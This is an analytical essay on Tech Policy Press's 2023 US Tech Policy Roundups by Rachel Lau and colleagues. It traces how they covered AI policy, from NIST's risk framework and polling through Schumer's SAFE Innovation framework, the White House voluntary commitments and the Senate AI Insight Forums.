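# Rachel Lau's Tech Policy Press roundups on US AI policy in 2023

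## Who wrote the roundups, how they were built, and what they said about AI up to May 2023

The US Tech Policy Roundup is a monthly review of American technology policy on the website Tech Policy Press. It covers events in Congress, the White House, the federal agencies, the courts and the technology companies, and collects reactions to them. The 2023 roundups gave much of their space to children's privacy, antitrust, TikTok and government surveillance, but AI went from one topic among several in January to the leading one by April. In December, *2023 US Tech Policy Year in Review* (Hart, Lau and Patlan, 2023) ranked AI first among the year's five main issues, while noting that few AI bills had passed.

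### The authors and their employer

Rachel Lau and Kennedy Patlan, both of Freedman Consulting, LLC, co-wrote every roundup from January to November 2023. Lau was a project manager there, working on technology, science and healthcare policy, according to Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Rachel Lau*. Carly Cramer was the third author from January to May. Alex Kennedy, whose work focuses on technology and civil rights, replaced her on Patlan, Kennedy and Lau's *June 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023), and J.J. Tolentino was a co-author from July to September.

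The series began before Lau joined it. Patlan, Shah and Kennedy (2022) wrote *June 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* for the same firm. Lau was on the byline by December 2022 and was still there when *June 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) covered the fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

The roundups have a joint byline, which limits what anyone can infer about Lau. No item has its own byline, the authors write as "we", and interns contributed to several of the roundups. Most sentences report what somebody else did or argued. The authors occasionally make their own judgments, such as a January forecast that the states would see the most significant action on technology policy over the next two years. Three people share the byline on that forecast, and nothing shows which of them held it or how strongly.

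The author notes usually state that the writers work with "leading public interest foundations and nonprofits", and Alexander Hart, the vice president who led that work at their firm, was the contact for feedback. The notes name no clients, so a reader cannot tell whether an advocacy group in a roundup, or a foundation that funds it, also pays the firm. That is a reason to watch which groups the authors quote, though it is not evidence of a slant. Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit that describes itself as editorially independent. It hired its first staff only in 2023 and relied heavily on outside writers, more than 200 of them that year (Hendrix, Lennett and colleagues, 2023, *Top 25 Most Read Pieces on Tech Policy Press in 2023*).

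### One roundup taken apart

*January 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023) used a layout that changed little over the rest of the year. It opens with an overview of the news in a few dense paragraphs, where most events get one sentence. The overview mentions in half a sentence that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, visited lawmakers in Washington. Three main items follow: the new House majority's plans to investigate technology companies, a risk framework for AI, and two Supreme Court cases about platforms' liability for what users post.

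Each main item has the same three parts, as the one on AI shows. Its summary reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26 after 18 months of work with companies and public bodies. Congress had ordered the framework in a 2020 law. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions, and *January 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Tolentino, 2024) later explained them more fully than the original item had. An organization *governs* by building a culture of risk management, *maps* the context in which a system will operate, *measures* the risks it has found, and *manages* them by deciding which to deal with first.

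The stakeholder response comes next. In this roundup, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the framework a good start that needed to become much more specific. A White House official praised the cooperation behind it, and a Republican committee chair welcomed its emphasis on transparency, privacy and reliability. The last part, "What We're Reading", lists articles with a line on each. This list included an op-ed in which Representative Ted Lieu called for a federal agency to regulate AI. Tech Policy Press's own articles appear regularly in these lists.

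After the main items, the roundups list new bills, with their sponsors and a short description of what each would do, and then give a page or so of poll results. They report that a group objected, and often why, but rarely compare reactions or assess whether an objection was right.

The bills came from the Tech Policy Tracker, Freedman Consulting's database of legislation and other policy proposals on platforms, AI and related subjects. Through July, the authors told readers that their analysis was based on it. In early 2023 the firm planned to archive the outgoing Congress's bills to make room for those of the new one, as Patlan, Lau and Cramer (2023) explained in *December 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup*. The firm stopped maintaining the database on September 1, 2023. In *August 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup*, Patlan, Lau and Tolentino (2023) promised that the old content would stay online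 at least until the end of the year and noted that its Creative Commons license let others build on it. The monthly articles continued, but readers no longer had a current list from the same team to check which bills the authors had left out.

### What binds whom

The January item describes the NIST framework as a set of recommendations but does not state outright that no company has to follow it. Whether compliance is required needs attention throughout the year, because the roundups put very different instruments side by side.

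A *framework* is either voluntary guidance, such as NIST's, or a politician's outline of a proposed law. A *bill* has no force until both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it (or Congress overrides a veto). If that doesn't happen by the end of the two-year Congress, the bill dies and has to be introduced again. A *voluntary pledge* is a company's promise. The government ordinarily cannot enforce it as a rule, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception. An *executive order* binds federal agencies, but it can impose requirements on private companies only through powers Congress has already granted, and a later president can revoke it.

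*February 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023) covered an executive order on racial equity that President Biden signed on February 16. The order directed agencies to root out bias in new technologies and to consult their civil rights offices about decisions on AI. The roundup quoted Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of rights groups, who supported the order but warned that executive orders are "only as strong as their implementation". President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

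### From February to May: existing law and requests for advice

In February and March, AI was still the second item in the roundups, after the State of the Union address in February and the campaign to ban TikTok in March. The AI coverage was mostly about harm to consumers, workers and people whom software screens or sorts. The February roundup covered a border agency's app that failed to register many asylum seekers with darker skin, and senators' demands that airport security stop using facial recognition. It also mentioned a House resolution that Representative Lieu had asked ChatGPT to write.

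A month later, *March 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023) reported that the agencies had begun to act. The National Labor Relations Board and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau agreed to share information about illegal surveillance of workers. The FTC warned companies about deepfakes and cloned voices, and a week later warned the public that scammers were imitating relatives on the phone. Both chambers of Congress held hearings, but Republicans boycotted the Senate's after Democrats refused to let the commentator Jordan Peterson testify remotely. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, published a long report that called for regulation in proportion to risk. Patlan, Lau and Cramer noted that it put much more weight on AI's benefits than the civil rights testimony had.

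AI became the lead topic in April. *April 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023) opened with a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office of the Commerce Department. NTIA asked the public which policies could create "earned trust" in AI systems, meaning that people outside a company could check that a system works as its maker claims. The questions covered safety testing, access to data, incentives for credible outside assurance, and whether areas such as healthcare and employment need their own approaches. Microsoft and the Leadership Conference both welcomed the consultation, and the Leadership Conference used its reply to stress algorithmic bias. The request for comment was not binding. It led to a March 2024 report in which NTIA recommended independent evaluation of high-risk systems, but the recommendations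 also lacked the force of law.

The same roundup covered Senator Chuck Schumer's first outline for AI legislation and a joint statement by four agencies with enforcement powers: the FTC, the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which polices discrimination at work. The agencies said that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems". An employer who unlawfully rejects applicants, for example, is not exempt just because software made the decision. The statement added no new rule, but it was arguably the most consequential AI news of the month because these agencies could open cases without waiting for Congress.

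In May 2023 the EEOC issued guidance on how the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to software that screens applicants and manages employees. In August it reached its first settlement in a lawsuit over AI bias. But the August roundup also cited reports that enforcement is difficult because such cases often depend on someone filing a charge, and most people do not know enough about AI's part in hiring to suspect bias. The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration.

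*May 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan, Lau and Cramer, 2023) opened by reporting that OpenAI chief Sam Altman had testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16 and had urged lawmakers to create an agency to regulate emerging technologies. It left out the part of his proposal that mattered most for later ones, which was that the agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses.

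The main AI item mentions Altman's testimony only in its reading list, through a Brookings Institution commentary prompted by it. The item deals with federal agencies and civil rights, covering a White House package of May 23 (a research roadmap, a request for advice on a national AI strategy, and an Education Department report on AI and learning) and the EEOC guidance. In the stakeholder response, 14 civil rights organizations warn that a proposed Indo-Pacific trade agreement could make AI harder to regulate, Human Rights Watch worries about misinformation in human rights investigations, and the American Civil Liberties Union asks Congress for stronger protections.

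### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In the spring of 2023, two public appeals brought a different worry into American politics, that AI more capable than any yet built might escape human control or cause a catastrophe. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of other leading laboratories and many prominent researchers.

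The roundups gave both appeals very little room. The March roundup, dated April 1, did not mention the letter. The only mention in these months was a subordinate clause in the April roundup, which said that several technology leaders, "including Elon Musk and Bill Gates", had called for a six-month hiatus. Musk did sign the letter, but Gates did not, and he told Reuters in early April that asking one group to pause would not solve the challenges.

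The May overview mentioned the extinction statement in one sentence, attached to the news of Altman's testimony, and the main AI item did not mention it at all. This was partly because the statement came out two days before the roundup, when most of the text was presumably finished. Patlan and colleagues had time to return to the subject the following month, but did so only in the reading list, which included an article in which Margrethe Vestager, the European Union's competition commissioner, called discrimination by AI a more pressing concern than any threat to human existence.

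Later mentions of existential risk are just as brief. Patlan, Lau and Tolentino's *July 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) lists it among the topics for Senate meetings. Patlan and Lau's *November 2023 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) reports Vice President Kamala Harris's argument that present discrimination and threats to democracy should count as existential too. The year-in-review mentions existential risk once, in a list that also includes deepfakes, healthcare and education.

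From January to May, the roundups' stakeholder responses on AI drew on civil rights and digital rights organizations, members of Congress, government officials, and some companies and business groups. None quoted an organization that works mainly on catastrophic risk. The first such organization to appear in those responses was the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, whose launch the August roundup noted in one sentence. Rights groups stayed prominent for the rest of the year. After the White House issued its AI order in October, *October 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (Patlan and Lau, 2023) quoted two civil rights leaders and linked to comments from eleven more organizations, including unions, consumer groups and digital rights advocates.

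The October roundup includes Senator Ted Cruz's complaint about lost American leadership, and November's includes objections from three industry associations. Patlan, Lau and Tolentino's *September 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup* (2023) includes the views of company executives. The gap in coverage concerns people who thought the largest danger lay in future systems, rather than industry or Republicans in general. This may be partly because the firm has nonprofit clients, or because civil rights groups had worked on algorithms in Washington for years and issued a statement on nearly every federal action. The roundups don't provide enough evidence to tell which.

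### What the polls can bear

Extreme risks are easier to find in the poll results at the end of the roundups than in the news items. The February roundup listed a Monmouth University poll in which 55 percent of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race. The May roundup listed a Quinnipiac University survey in which 54 percent thought AI was a danger to humanity and 31 percent expected it to be a benefit. The September roundup included a survey of 213 computer science professors, of whom only about one in five were sure that AI would stay within human control.

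These lists include sample sizes and dates, which many news reports omit, but they do little to explain results that seem to contradict each other. The August roundup cited a July YouGov poll of 1,001 registered voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, in which 72 percent wanted AI development to slow down and 8 percent wanted it to speed up. The October roundup cited a late-August survey of 2,252 adults by the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), in which only 19 percent of Americans called AI a critical issue, the second-lowest share among 20 issues.

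The gap is too large to be due to chance. For simple random samples of these sizes, the margin of error is about three percentage points in the first poll and two in the second. The populations differ a little, since not every adult is a registered voter, but that would hardly move a result by fifty points. The questions differ much more. The first is about which direction people prefer and the second is about how much the subject matters today, so someone can want AI to slow down and still care far more about prices or crime. If the same people had given both sets of answers, at least 53 percent of them (72 minus 19) would have wanted a slowdown without regarding AI as critical.

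The January roundup included a similar pair of poll results on the technology industry as a whole. Sixty-four percent of adults agreed that the major companies had too much power, while 1 percent of midterm voters named regulating them as the most important issue in deciding their vote. The second kind of result is often more useful to a politician, because a preference that doesn't decide votes puts little pressure on Congress.

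The wording of a poll can affect its results as much as the choice of question. Two polls in the November roundup took place within four days of each other. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute found that 96 percent of respondents thought it at least somewhat important for the government to regulate AI. Morning Consult, a commercial pollster, found that 27 percent considered regulating AI a top priority and another 33 percent thought it important but a lower priority, for a total of 60 percent. It is easy to agree that regulation is "at least somewhat important", while a question about priorities reminds people that other issues compete for attention.

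Offering a middle option has a similar effect. When Monmouth let people answer that AI would do equal amounts of good and harm, 46 percent chose that answer, 41 percent expected more harm and 9 percent expected more good. The authors reported Quinnipiac's result as a split between people who see danger and people who see benefit.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which sponsored the poll, aimed to develop policies against the most extreme AI risks, so it had an interest in showing that voters shared its concern. One of its July questions repeated the extinction statement almost word for word, and 70 percent agreed. People tend to agree with a serious-sounding statement when an interviewer reads it to them, and this question offered no competing view. Patlan and colleagues reported the institute's launch and its poll in separate parts of the same roundup, without connecting them.

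The roundups did label other sponsors. The February roundup identified the American Principles Project as a "right-leaning think tank", and the June one called the American Edge Project "Facebook-funded". They gave the institute no such label when they mentioned its polls in August and two more in November.

None of this makes the 72 percent false, since a sponsor can choose a favorable question without falsifying the answers. When the institute asked about something other pollsters had also asked, its result was similar to theirs. It found 56 percent in favor of a federal agency to regulate AI, compared with 55 percent in Monmouth's January poll and 54 percent in Morning Consult's May poll. The best evidence in the roundups of a change in opinion is a question that the Pew Research Center asked twice. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose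 from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023.

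## June to August 2023: Schumer's SAFE Innovation framework and the companies' voluntary commitments

### From four guardrails to five aims

Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate's Democratic majority leader in 2023, largely controlled which bills reached a vote there, so his plans for AI mattered more than most members'. On April 13, the week China released its own approach to regulating AI, he launched a first outline with four "guardrails". Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists them as Who, Where, How and Protect. The first three would inform users and give the government the data it needed to regulate AI, and the fourth would align AI systems with American values. All four depended on requiring companies to let independent experts review and test an AI system before its release or update, and to give users access to the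 results.

In the April roundup, Patlan and colleagues reported that developers would have to disclose their data sources and ethical boundaries, and that at least four Republican senators might be interested. They didn't name the guardrails or mention the independent tests, which would arguably have affected companies most.

The testing requirement was gone by June 21, when Schumer presented the SAFE Innovation framework at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The one-page framework, published by Senate Democrats, has five aims. *Security* covers national defense, adversaries' use of AI, and workers who lose their jobs to it. *Accountability* covers misinformation, bias, copyright, other intellectual property, and legal liability. Under *Foundations*, AI systems would have to align with democratic values, and the United States would protect its elections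 and stop the Chinese government from writing the rules for AI. *Explain* means working out what information the government needs from developers and deployers, and what the public needs to know about a system, its data, or its content. *Innovation* means supporting American AI, including new work on security and transparency.

Schumer's speech, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* (2023), clarifies these headings. Schumer compared job losses from AI to those from globalization, which he said Congress had been "far too slow" to address. His examples under accountability included companies that track children or exploit people with addictions, and under foundations they included fabricated footage of candidates in the 2024 election. He called explainability perhaps the greatest challenge. He said companies should have to show users,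 in simple terms, why a system gave a particular answer and where the answer came from, without revealing their algorithms. He left it to experts and the companies to work out how.

In the June roundup, Patlan and colleagues summarized each aim in a phrase. They got the outline right but left out liability and China. They also put innovation last, as the one-page text does, without mentioning that Schumer had called it the plan's "north star." His emphasis on innovation suggests how he would have settled a conflict between the aims.

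The framework contained no bill text, created no duties and gave agencies nothing to enforce. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, noted in its July newsletter that Schumer had not endorsed any specific legislation. Axios (2023) reported that committee chairs would still have to propose the bills after the AI Insight Forums in the fall, which formed the second half of the plan. The June roundup fairly described the framework as a way of setting priorities. It also listed some bills, including one from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would deny generative AI the legal immunity that platforms have for their users' posts.

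Schumer put some AI provisions into legislation that summer through an amendment to the annual defense bill, though they were modest compared with his speech. Raul and Syeda (2023) write in *Schumer Framework May Forge US Model On AI Governance* that the provisions included reports from financial regulators on the use of AI and a Defense Department program to reward people who find flaws in its AI tools.

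### Rights groups, advisers and the dispute over breadth

The June roundup's main AI item covered Schumer's plan alongside two documents that started from civil rights. On June 13, the Leadership Conference, the Center for Democracy and Technology and more than 60 other groups wrote to three White House offices to ask the administration to put into effect the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document from October 2022 that sets five principles for automated systems. They proposed doing this through the Office of Management and Budget, which can instruct federal agencies without a new law. This was a more direct path to binding rules than Schumer's framework offered, but the rules would cover only the government's own conduct.

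The other document was the first report of the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the president. It proposed 24 actions, many of them about federal AI leadership, research and training. In a section for individual views, four members (Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale) asked the committee to put civil and human rights ahead of corporate concerns. They wanted its future work to follow the Blueprint and address AI in policing, healthcare, housing, hiring and public benefits. Patlan and colleagues gave this minority view about as much space as the report itself. They dated the report's release to June 22, but CSET listed it as a May publication, and the April roundup had already reported 23 recommendations from the committee. June 22 may be the date of a formal release.

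Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, and Paul Barrett of New York University credited Schumer with a serious and systematic approach in their article *To Legislate on AI, Schumer Should Start with the Basics* (2023), which also ran in Just Security. But they argued that the government should first apply existing consumer protection, competition and privacy law to AI companies, and give the FTC the money and staff to do it.

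Their most specific complaint was that the framework never mentions privacy, although weak protection of personal data makes biased algorithms and personalized disinformation worse. A major privacy bill already existed, but Schumer had reportedly refused to bring it to a vote the year before. Hendrix and Barrett also warned against giving too much say to technology executives, who often welcome regulation in public and oppose the details in private. The June roundup included the article in its reading list, identified Hendrix as the site's editor, and mentioned the warning about big companies but not the argument about privacy.

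Schumer argued that Congress needed a broader approach because it had almost no experience with AI to build on, and because ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, would produce rules for a technology that had already changed. A company might also hold back from adding safeguards if its competitors did not have to add them. Raul and Syeda, lawyers at Sidley Austin, thought the plan could become the American model because it was bipartisan, put innovation first, and had drawn a friendly response from the US Chamber of Commerce. TechNet, an association of technology executives, also praised it.

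That support was easy to win because there was no bill text yet to oppose. R Street Institute's *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* (2023) made this point from a free-market perspective, arguing that each topic added to a bill brings in more lawmakers and interest groups with a reason to block it. Congress had failed for years to pass a law on driverless cars, a much smaller subject. The institute expected no comprehensive AI act in the near term and recommended separate bills on narrow problems, such as AI in political advertising or nuclear launch systems.

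The forecast proved correct. Schumer's group produced a policy roadmap in May 2024, and Miller and Hendrix (2024) found in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* that few people outside industry were happy with it. Schumer lost the majority in January 2025 without having passed a comprehensive law. Hendrix and Barrett's route may not have worked better, since the privacy bill they favored has not become law either.

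### Eight commitments and their small print

Companies could act faster than Congress, and on July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight commitments. In the July roundup, Patlan and colleagues summarized them in three points: testing by security experts before release, sharing of safety information, and ways to make clear that content comes from generative AI.

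| Commitment | What the companies agreed to do | In the July roundup? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Have staff and independent experts probe new models for dangers ("red-teaming"), including help with weapons or hacking, self-replication and bias | Yes |
| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum on safety standards, and work toward sharing information on risks with companies and governments | Yes |
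| 3. Model weights | Protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and from insiders | No |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses | No |
| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or records of origin for audio and visual content, and tools to check them | Yes, but without the limit to audio and visual content |
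| 6. Public reports | Publish each significant new model's safety tests, limitations and effects on society | Only as sharing with "external stakeholders" |
| 7. Research on social risks | Study bias, discrimination and privacy, and protect children | No |
| 8. Social benefits | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and public education about AI | No |

The summary also left out which models the commitments covered. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The promises to test models and publish reports therefore did not cover the chatbots people were using that summer. It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If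 it meant the release date, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models that the commitments did not cover.

The commitments set no penalties, deadlines or procedure for checking compliance. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described them as "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Even in an FTC deception case, it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise as vague as "empowering trust and safety teams".

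The stakeholder reactions in the July roundup don't directly judge the commitments. Two civil rights leaders praised Vice President Harris, who had met them to discuss AI risks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint, came closest by arguing that the administration already had what it needed for an effective executive order. Biden was preparing one, which built on the commitments when it came out in October. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2023). Schumer reached the same conclusion and offered the SAFE Innovation framework as the way to achieve such regulation (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Statement on President Biden Securing Safety Commitments*, 2023).

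The stakeholder response also reported that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of the most advanced models. Patlan and colleagues presented this as a separate initiative. But all four companies had just promised, in the second commitment, to set up or join such a forum, so they were at least partly carrying out that promise. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

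Eight more companies made commitments on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Patlan and colleagues covered the news in one sentence of the September roundup and named four of the eight companies.

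The list of commitments stayed the same, but the scope changed. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies them to any model a company makes that is more powerful than that company's own best model so far. Without this change, several of the new companies would have promised very little, because they were unlikely ever to build a model beyond the industry frontier.

In the year-in-review, Hart and colleagues dated the first round of commitments to June, but their own firm's July roundup shows that this is wrong.

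### What the companies did

The best evidence on compliance comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, the 15 from 2023 plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team then settled the rest.

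The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that made their commitments in July averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged about 45. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, but they are also among the largest or best-funded developers of advanced models, so their scores don't show that the Forum made a difference.

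Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies scored no more than two thirds each, which makes the average at most 21 percent. Bounties and other rewards for outside reports averaged 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, and only those two had tested for every risk the text lists. The average for marking AI content was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or visual models got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent.

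A company can score zero in this study without having broken its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that it complied. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Nobody knows how much of this the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues consider the lack of monitoring a basic flaw in the commitments' design, and the difficulty of answering these questions two years later supports their view.

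Later evidence relates less directly to the 2023 text. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found in 2025 that companies were engaging less with its requests for information. Anthropic was one of six companies whose information the researchers had to collect themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the reviewers found that the leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. It gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. The institute also organized the 2023 pause letter,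 so it judges companies by a stricter standard than the one in the White House text.

### From promises to state law

Some of the commitments have become legal duties under state law, though not federal law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased model weights, which makes the commitment with the weakest public record partly a legal requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

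Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No other state had required this. Schumer's April outline would have gone further by requiring an independent test before every release. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risks, so it does little for the commitments on bias, watermarks or social benefits.

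Until the Illinois audits begin, outside testing depends largely on what each company allows. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both arrangements go well beyond the 2023 commitment to draw on independent experts, which gave those experts no right to publish their findings.

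## September to December 2023: the AI Insight Forums and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Schumer's AI Insight Forums began on September 13, 2023, the day after the second group of companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. He had set out his aims in June in the SAFE Innovation framework, and he wanted the forums, nine private meetings with outside experts, to teach senators enough to write the bills. That week, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a public hearing on their already published outline for an AI law.

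### The first forum

Patlan and colleagues reported in the September roundup that more than 65 senators attended the forum. The guests included Google's Sundar Pichai, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, along with Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and Deb Raji, a Mozilla Foundation fellow. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), Schumer said the purpose was "building a foundation for bipartisan AI policy that Congress can pass."

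All 22 guests raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, as Miller recorded in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). Some wanted Congress to create an AI agency to do it, and others preferred to use existing bodies such as NIST. Patlan and colleagues gave this dispute one sentence and didn't say who took which side. Outsiders knew little about the meeting beyond official statements, leaks and what participants chose to tell reporters.

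The senators also disagreed about timing. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, said Congress could finish AI legislation within a year. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican and one of Schumer's three co-hosts, warned that Congress was not ready to regulate the industry. Schumer expected AI legislation to develop as the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had, with committees using technical advice to write bipartisan bills. That comparison works better for research funding than for regulation. Companies had more reason to fight over the details of a safety or liability law, which would cost them money, than over the CHIPS Act, which gave them billions of dollars.

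Some senators objected to the forums' format. Schumer and his co-hosts guided the questions, and the other senators could neither speak nor question the guests, according to a schedule that Axios (2023) obtained. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "a terrible precedent" to let technology giants talk to senators in private without facing tough questions. Hawley also wanted the forums open to the public.

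Other critics objected to the guest list. Janet Murguía, who led the Hispanic civil rights organization UnidosUS, asked for "more segments of society" at the next forum. Raji argued that the most reliable experts on AI's harms work outside corporations. Miller estimated that about 60 percent of the guests were public figures from well-known technology companies.

Schumer had defended the format in July, saying he wanted leading experts to talk to one another and look for consensus while senators and their staff "just listen", as VentureBeat reported. After the first forum he said the participants had "talked to each other unvarnished" (Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). Rounds told MeriTalk that guests might be more candid behind closed doors. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why senators had to stay silent. Letting senators ask questions in a private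 meeting would have kept the candor and met half of Warren's objection.

### Nine forums on six days

Miller's tracker lists the guests and subjects of every forum. The last column of the table shows how much of this information appeared in the roundups.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | In the roundups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Opening discussion of AI's risks, uses and regulation | 22 | Main item |
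| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 | Short entry |
| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 | No |
| 4 | November 1 | "High impact" uses, such as finance and health | 16 | No |
| 5 | November 8 | Democracy and elections | 18 | Subject only |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 | Subject only |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | Subject only |
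| 8 | December 6 | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | No |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 | No |

In the November roundup, Patlan and Lau wrote that Schumer had held "three additional" forums that month, but he held five. Their own coverage shows the mistake. Their October roundup recorded the second forum on October 24, and the photo caption in the November roundup labels the November 29 forum the seventh. The subjects they listed match forums five to seven, so they probably overlooked the two held on November 1, which the October roundup, dated November 2, had also left out.

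The omission is odd, since the roundups usually followed these subjects closely. Five of the 15 guests at the workforce forum came from unions. At the forum on high-impact uses, guests discussed AI in hiring, housing and lending. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argued that some products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, may not work for anyone, which is a different problem from bias. Several attendees said the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI got a notable share of the two hours.

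The guest lists became more balanced after September. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The final forum was less balanced. Most of its 21 guests came from technology and defense, while two civil liberties groups and one union were represented. Senators' interest fell sharply. Apart from the four hosts, Miller lists eleven senators who came to at least part of the November 8 forums, five who came to the one on national security and two who came to the one on doomsday scenarios. If the forums were meant to educate the whole Senate, they reached most senators for only one day.

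Guests at the later forums disagreed on more specific questions. Most agreed that AI legislation needed rules on privacy, which Hendrix and Barrett had criticized Schumer for leaving out of his framework. But Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation wanted a general consumer privacy law right away, while Zachary Lipton of the healthcare company Abridge preferred AI rules for particular applications. On copyright, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported a draft bill against unauthorized digital replicas of performers, but the film studios' association wanted stronger free speech protections before it would support the bill.

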